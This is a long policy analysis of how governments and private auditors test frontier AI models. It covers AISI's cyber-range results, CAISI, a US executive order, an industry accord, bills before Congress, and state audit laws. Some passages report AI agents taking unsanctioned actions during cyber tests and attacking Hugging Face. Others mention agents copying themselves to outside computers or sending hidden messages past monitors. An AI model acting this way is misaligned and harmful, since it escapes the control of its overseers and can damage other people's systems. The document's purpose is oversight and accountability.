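In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. CEPA reports that AISI was the only tester outside the United States with access and published its evaluation within a week. According to CEPA, AISI warned in the evaluation that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes a more modest test, which simulated an attack on a "small, weakly defended network". Success in that test would reveal little about well-protected infrastructure.

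AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how AISI built it with the help of SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the network's defences. These were much stronger than those of the network in April, and the builders had not deliberately included a way to break in. Each model received only the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems and had to work out how to do it without human help.

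On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for the newer model, presumably from a single fast run. Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

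Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a real company. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked the latest security updates, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

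AISI still calls the result a "floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with more money, better tools or a human guide. This fits with the NCSC's warning. The test may understate what the models can do while overstating how easily they would defeat a company with an alert security team. Success in every run is also weaker evidence if there were few runs. A model with a true success rate of only 74 percent would still succeed in all of a set of ten runs about one time in 20.

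A private laboratory with enough money and a willing developer could probably have built Zero Energy, since a private company helped AISI build it. The government's advantage was in how the findings were used. Alongside the results, the NCSC advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments and disconnect systems that do not need the internet. Burnham had received the findings before he spoke to Parliament about AI the previous day. Published findings usually prompt much less of a response, although AISI's results did not oblige OpenAI to act.

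The public learned of AISI's results later than ministers did. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Giving a public tester early access therefore doesn't guarantee that the public is warned early. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers received the model with stricter safeguards. Those safeguards may well make the product much safer than the tested model, but Zero Energy did not measure them.

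### When AISI's own agents misbehaved

AISI's testing can also be dangerous. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 runs of tasks that involved looking for software flaws, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper. If no run included more than one such action, about 16 percent of the runs were affected. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but whether it misbehaves more often than other models depends on how many of the 122 runs used it.

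The Hugging Face attack also began with agents in a cyber test. A government tester that gives agents tools for attacking computers runs the same kind of risk as OpenAI did, because an agent can leave its assigned task even when the tester is free of commercial pressure. AISI has to contain its tests as carefully as a developer should, and the public has the same reason to want someone else to check AISI's containment as a developer's.

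### The American request to test first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior American official said the US government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

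That is a reasonable security concern, since a model that can find flaws in government computers is dangerous in the wrong hands. But an American review that lasted until launch would leave AISI no time to test the model before release. Earlier in September, de Zoete had told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

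The American official had described the request as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out", but the American government soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days. The interruption may have been longer, because 17 days is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, and AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 before the first. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least OpenAI has resumed cooperation.

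The AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test open-weight models if every developer refused to give it access, because anyone can download them. It found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Britain could therefore use open-weight models to learn what frontier models were capable of roughly half a year earlier, which is useful for planning national defences but too late to influence a launch. AISI could also pay to test most closed models once they were on sale, but not a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer sells only to selected Americans.

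### Power and legitimacy without a law

Sunak founded AISI on the argument that only states have the power and legitimacy to protect people from the risks of frontier AI, but AISI has no legal power over developers. In September 2026, the American government could affect AISI's access to the leading companies' models by making a request, because those companies are American. A state's power to test frontier models therefore depends partly on where the developers are, and Britain has less of this power than Sunak's argument implied.

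Britain could gain more power by law, for instance by requiring developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in the country. A developer that objected could launch the model elsewhere and withhold it from Britain, so the rule would work only if access to British customers was worth more to the company than avoiding the test. The rule also would not cover a dangerous model that the company kept for its own use abroad.

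AISI has a better claim to legitimacy than METR and Apollo, which have no comparable duty to the public. Its director answers questions from parliamentary committees, and the ministers who fund it answer to voters. On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham cited a letter from AISI when he warned Parliament that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work well enough on much more capable systems, though it was "highly uncertain" about the overall forecast. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A private assessor could have reached the same conclusion, but would have found it harder to get a prime minister to respond this way.

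AISI's case for state testing is narrower than Sunak's. *Early lessons* argues that independent testers can check companies' claims without a conflict of interest, help developers improve their models, advance the science of testing and keep governments informed. It says that governments and other third parties can all provide these benefits. The only advantage it claims for state bodies alone is that they can use national security information in tests, which matters for only some of the risks.

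Working for the government also creates a conflict of interest. AISI is now in the centre of government alongside a new AI Taskforce that is supposed to unlock AI's opportunities for growth, and AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, advises that taskforce on security. AISI also has ties to industry. Leung once led OpenAI's governance team, one of the institute's research directors came from Google DeepMind, and AISI has a research agreement with that company. People with this experience are hard to find elsewhere, and none of these ties has visibly softened a result. Still, AISI has reason to be tactful because it needs developers' goodwill and reports to a government that wants AI investment.

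### Parliament's calls for legislation

Two of AISI's leaders, Ilott and Leung, wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament would establish it. They called this a critical step towards the "power and independence" AISI needed.

The government repeated the promise in its reply to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published on 10 January 2025 as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that the government agreed AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies that build the most powerful models. But the law firm Wiggin quotes the reply as saying that a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration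 with AI developers". On that description, the law would have made it harder for a minister to abolish AISI, but would not have let AISI demand access to a model or delay a release.

In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, a peer said that voluntary approaches were failing and asked for binding legislation with "clear mandates, not advisory powers" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). On 4 June, the Lords heard another call to write principles such as accountability and assurance into law (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

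The government has held that existing laws apply to AI and that AISI helps the state understand it better. One witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that AISI "complements the regulatory regimes we have". On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), went a little further and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though he added that the government would not rely on law alone. Five weeks later, and 22 months after the reply to the MPs, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no legal power to compel companies to share their models.

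One proposal is for AISI to depend less on early access to models. It could help private testing firms grow by supplying shared software and helping to set the standards that firms must meet to test AI for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms. AISI already gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and other governments and some developers use it. Under this plan, the state would do more to set standards and less of the testing, and it would be harder for a single foreign government to interrupt its work. But private firms would also need access to unreleased models, so testing would still depend on developers' consent.

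Burnham's proposals of 30 November do not solve that problem either. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

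## US government testing and the national-security argument

The American government has more influence over the leading frontier developers than Britain does. It also holds secret information about weapons and foreign threats that helps in judging how dangerous a model is. Supporters of government testing argue that outsiders cannot judge risks to national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian body in the Commerce Department, already tests models before release. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, has also had a role.

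### The premises of the argument

Sunak said in 2023 that only governments could properly assess these risks. A full version of his argument needs four premises:

- Governments have secret knowledge of weapons and threats, and testers need it to judge some dangers.
- The law forbids officials to share part of this knowledge with people who lack a security clearance.
- Some tests must take place in secure facilities, because the questions or the model's answers may be secret.
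- The importance of a dangerous ability depends on what hostile states and groups can already do, and intelligence agencies know the most about that.

Together, these premises make a good case that the government must take part in some tests. They don't show that only the government can run them, because it can give outsiders the security clearances to do the work. Private contractors manage the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the country's nuclear weapons, and their employees hold the necessary clearances.

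### Nuclear weapons as an example

The national-security argument for government testing is strongest for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about how to design and make them and produce the material they need. The government has long held that such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen an official document. A developer that pushed its own model to design a weapon might therefore create information that its staff have no right to possess.

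Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about building a nuclear weapon, and a physicist without a security clearance can check 70 of the answers against published work. The other 30 concern steps that governments have kept secret, so the physicist cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Those 30 matter most, because a terrorist could look up the other 70 without the model.

Grading a model's answers can reveal secret information. If a model gives eight possible values for a secret measurement and a government expert says which one is right, anyone who hears the answer learns the value. The expert may therefore have to tell the developer only that the model provides too much information about a broad subject, which gives the developer little help in correcting it.

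The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, has found a partial solution with Anthropic. The agency began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency and the department's laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The agency drew up a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share, and Anthropic's engineers built the classifier from that list. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

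The agency used its knowledge to list the signs the classifier should look for, and the company could build the classifier without seeing the underlying secrets. The public can check little of this arrangement, because nobody without a clearance can tell whether the agency listed the right signs.

### Which risks the argument covers

The case for government testing weakens as less of the relevant knowledge is secret.

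| Risk | Secret knowledge that would help a tester | Support for government testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Weapon designs and ways of producing the material | Strong |
| Cyberattacks | Undisclosed software flaws, weaknesses in government systems and the abilities of hostile states | Strong for judging the results, weaker for running the tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Past weapons programmes and what hostile groups are attempting | Moderate, because much of the science is public |
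| Loss of control | Very little | Weak |
| Bias | Very little | Weak |

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. The evidence for it is in training records, the model's written reasoning and the developer's monitoring logs. METR used no classified information to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Classified intelligence could help to estimate how much damage an escaped model might do, for example to military networks, but it reveals little about whether the model would try to escape. A government may still have good reasons to test for loss of control, such as its independence from the developer, but it needs to argue for them separately from the national-security argument.

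### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name in June 2025 as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The center kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and within a year the administration was itself citing national security to justify the tests.

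The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models.

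Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have weaker safeguards or none. CAISI can use these versions to estimate how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole it, but not to determine whether the version on sale is safe.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI, a civilian body, can therefore bring in people who know the relevant classified information without handing the whole evaluation to an intelligence agency. CAISI runs its own evaluations, but the developers decide whether to change anything, and NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

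Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. If the 40 evaluations all took place between August 2024 and May 2026, the center completed about two a month. At that rate, $10 million a year would come to little more than $400,000 per evaluation, even if the center did nothing else. That is enough for automated benchmarks and some expert work, but not for many large red-teaming exercises of the kind Stein and colleagues describe.

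Outsiders need more than the number of these evaluations to judge them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Reports in June 2026 also described limits on what CAISI could publish. Secrecy is easier to defend for an answer that would help somebody build a weapon than for facts such as how long a test took, whether the developer restricted access or whether it corrected the faults.

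### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after rejecting an earlier draft hours before a planned ceremony. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release. Trump said at the time that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. The final order shortened the period to 30 days, which his AI adviser, David Sacks, welcomed because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases".

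Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed it. A developer can ask for this decision while still working on the model, and can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order says early access should help secure critical infrastructure, and it mentions hospitals, banks and local utilities among the operators that might use covered models.

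The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can refuse the review and release a covered model anyway, but it has no say over the designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, made the same point on X.

Because the threshold is classified, developers may not know in advance whether their model will cross it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The firm also warns that voluntary rules can become an expected standard of care once most companies follow them. A developer that refused a review and later caused a disaster would have trouble explaining its refusal to a court or to customers.

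Thirty days is a reasonable time for many tests, though AISI can need longer to work through all its tiers. It is also a maximum, so a developer may offer less. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to participate or the criteria may be too narrow. It adds that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, although the national-security argument is stronger for nuclear weapons. A model could therefore stay below the NSA's threshold and still behave badly or help somebody design a biological weapon. CAISI may test for some of these dangers, but they do not count towards the designation. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift in American policy from safety, including whether models follow human values, to security against threats such as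 cyberattacks.

Another objection is that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argued that this arrangement lacks validation by outsiders with the technical expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers.

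This proposal answers the claim that secrecy requires officials to do the testing. But the tests would be less independent of the government than of developers, because the same agencies fund the centres. A laboratory that relies on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that the NSA's benchmark is poor.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

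The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework for the voluntary review. They presented it to a group of developers at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. As far as news coverage shows, it remained unpublished in early December.

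People who attended the meetings or heard about them have described some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) says the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

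The results of testing a nearly finished model apply to the product customers will get. But testing this late leaves little time to fix problems, and it misses dangers that arise earlier in development, as in the Hugging Face attack.

The framework excludes open models, which anybody can download, and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. But early testing is most valuable for open models, because developers cannot recall the copies if somebody finds a danger later. The exclusion may protect open research. However, open models trail closed ones by only months in AISI's cyber tests, so an ability that worried the NSA in a closed model could soon be freely available in an open one without a review.

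A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that when the White House shared the final text of the framework in August, companies could not scan or photograph it and were largely relying on memory. One source summarised the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean", and several questions remained open, including who would see the models and how a company should approach the government.

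Publishing the cyber benchmark could help developers train their models to pass it and could show attackers which abilities worry the NSA. This is a good reason to classify the benchmark, but not the whole framework, which the order left unclassified. A White House official told Axios that "unclassified" did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In that answer, the official did not explain what harm would come from publishing the length of a review or the qualifications of a trusted partner.

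Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Small companies may find it hard to prepare for a review when they haven't seen the rules, while their larger rivals helped revise a draft. In this respect, the secrecy benefits the established companies under review more than the public.

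### The government's own conflicts of interest

A government may want to use the dangerous abilities it tests for. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the security agencies to cooperate with developers so that agency staff can widely use the most advanced models. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence. If it finds that a model is unusually good at hacking, its cyberdefense staff may want the developer to restrict that ability, while its intelligence staff may want to use it. The order contains no rule to separate these interests.

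The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how a buyer's interests can conflict with safety. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen restrictions on the use of its models for autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Tom's Hardware reported in May that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months and that two lawsuits were still undecided. A government is free to choose another supplier, but this one also penalised Anthropic for keeping a safeguard. CAISI continued to test Anthropic's models under a separate agreement despite the dispute.

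The same dispute affected CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his post as director after four days. The *Washington Post* reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Burns had moved across the country for the job and given up his Anthropic equity, which removed his most obvious financial stake in the company. Officials could still reasonably worry about a director who would test his recent employer, but the administration was also in open conflict with Anthropic. Whatever the exact reason, Burns's removal showed his successor, Chris Fall, that a director can lose the post within days.

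The administration later required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how this affects companies' willingness to cooperate under the order. The suspension may have been a sensible response to a serious danger, but the government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Outsiders cannot rule out another motive without seeing at least some of the test results or an independent review of them.

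The government also promotes the industry. The executive order opens with praise for American AI companies and a promise not to burden them with regulation. NIST's announcement describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the government, so the center has to support developers while it looks for faults in their models. Competition with other countries adds to the pressure to support developers. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for rejecting the draft order, and the final version cut the review period by two-thirds. This rivalry also affected allies when the government asked developers to let American agencies review new models before AISI did.

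A developer testing itself has an interest in finding its model safe, so readers can be more skeptical of favorable results than of unfavorable ones. A government's bias is harder to correct for because its direction can vary. Officials may be lenient with a company whose technology the military wants and harsh with one that has refused a military request. Courts and Congress can check such abuses, as the judge did in Anthropic's case, but they usually act long after the decision to launch a model.

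### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, one of the five developers with a CAISI agreement, did not sign the accord.

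Each company promised four layers of checks. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent board committee will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensure that the company corrects any faults.

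Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single way to test. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they will influence what the auditors measure.

Checking that a control works as intended is less demanding than checking that a model is safe. Suppose a company designs a monitor to detect an AI agent that copies itself to an outside computer, but not one that sends secret messages to other agents. An auditor could correctly report that the monitor works as intended and still miss the second danger. To find it, the auditor would have to question which dangers the company chose to monitor. The accord permits auditors to do this but does not clearly require it.

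US officials and the accord's signatories set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. The companies face no penalty for missing these dates.

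The accord fits poorly with the claim that only governments can test for national-security risks. Its controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the Trump administration has left assessing them to auditors hired by the companies. The auditors could consult cleared experts or rely on CAISI's results, but the accord does not require companies to arrange either. Private assessment makes more sense for loss of control, where official secrets matter little, provided the auditor is independent enough.

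### CAISI's future and bills for mandatory testing

At the end of November 2026, CAISI still had no permanent basis in law, so the executive branch, which had created and renamed it, could also abolish it. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on the number of technical experts it could hire.

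By late November, the larger sum was again under consideration. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a bill from the summer that would establish CAISI and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. House Republicans hoped to approve it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. This budget would be ten times the center's current one and somewhat larger than AISI's. It would allow more thorough tests, but a permanent center would still need developers' consent unless Congress also gave it a right of access.

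Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

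Each review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release it anyway. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. How well the bill worked would depend heavily on how many skilled testers the NSA had.

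Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. The government can solve the clearance problem by granting private testers clearances. Capacity is a problem for public testers too, as CAISI's budget shows. His argument supports compulsory access, which no private organisation can impose, better than it supports having officials run every test.

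Other bills give the government a narrower role. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would require developers to report incidents, assess safety continuously and undergo independent audits, so private auditors would gather much of the evidence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover models that developers use only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

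Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models. Unlike Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, it would put a civilian agency in charge and keep the tests further from the NSA's intelligence work. NIST would still need help from the security agencies to judge the most secret risks, but CAISI already gets such help through its taskforce.

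The new Congress will determine whether any of these bills can pass. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is reworking it and may go ahead without him. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

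Trump could veto any such bill. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. The unanimous committee vote on CAISI suggests that both parties may support a permanent public tester, but it doesn't show whether they would give that tester power over a release.

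## Private auditors under public rules in Illinois, California and the EU

A government can regulate frontier developers without testing their models itself by setting the rules, requiring developers to hire private auditors, and checking the auditors' work. Illinois requires the largest developers to undergo an annual audit but does not approve the auditors. California will approve auditors but does not require developers to hire one. The European Union expects developers to arrange outside evaluations, and its executive body, the European Commission, can also evaluate models itself.

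### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an ambitious version of this approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide which outcomes it wants, such as a limit on how often a product causes accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and decide how to monitor their clients. The government would monitor the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

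The main attraction of a private regulator is expertise, because it could pay market salaries, unlike most public bodies. It would also profit from inventing a better or cheaper test. In Stein and colleagues' terms, the private regulator would carry out all three steps of the audit, and the state would only have to judge whether the regulator was doing its job.

That judgement is easy when accidents are common, as with driverless cars, and hard when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose a good regulator keeps its clients' combined risk of a disaster at 1 percent a year, and a careless one lets it rise to 5 percent. The good regulator has a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99¹⁰), and the careless one has a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰). The government could not rely on their records to tell them apart. It would have to examine their methods, which requires much of the expertise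 it had hoped to leave to the market.

### Illinois: a compulsory annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

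From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI companies to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. These requirements cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one of several ways, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control.

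The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as capability thresholds, incident response, and the risks of models used only internally, but it lets the developer set the thresholds and choose the tests. If a developer promises a full round of testing for every new version of a model and skips one, the auditor should report it, but a developer that promises only annual testing can skip the same round and still pass.

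The act gives auditors considerably better access than voluntary assessors have negotiated at OpenAI. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail. METR's August 2026 agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's handling of the Hugging Face incident, and a developer would find it harder to keep such a subject out of an Illinois audit. However, the act counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it defines the other kinds almost as narrowly.

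The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which names everyone involved and discloses their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and security information but must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact the same kinds of information.

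If a developer fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the audit duty covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A thorough audit might cost about as much, so a developer that cared only about money would have little reason to obey in the first year. The act does not let the auditor or the state stop a release. It also contains no register of auditors and no penalty for careless ones.

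### California: approved auditors without a duty to hire one

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a public seal of approval for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as the country's first state framework for independently assessing AI's safety risks.

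By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical skill, methods and independence, and to create a procedure for suspending or removing organisations that fall short. A designated organisation may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in who may audit them.

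Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but the statute gives them a small incentive to do so. A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat the fact that the developer had an audit under an approved standard as relevant but not conclusive. This wording covers any such audit, whatever its result, though an audit that found serious faults would presumably help the developer only if the developer had then corrected them.

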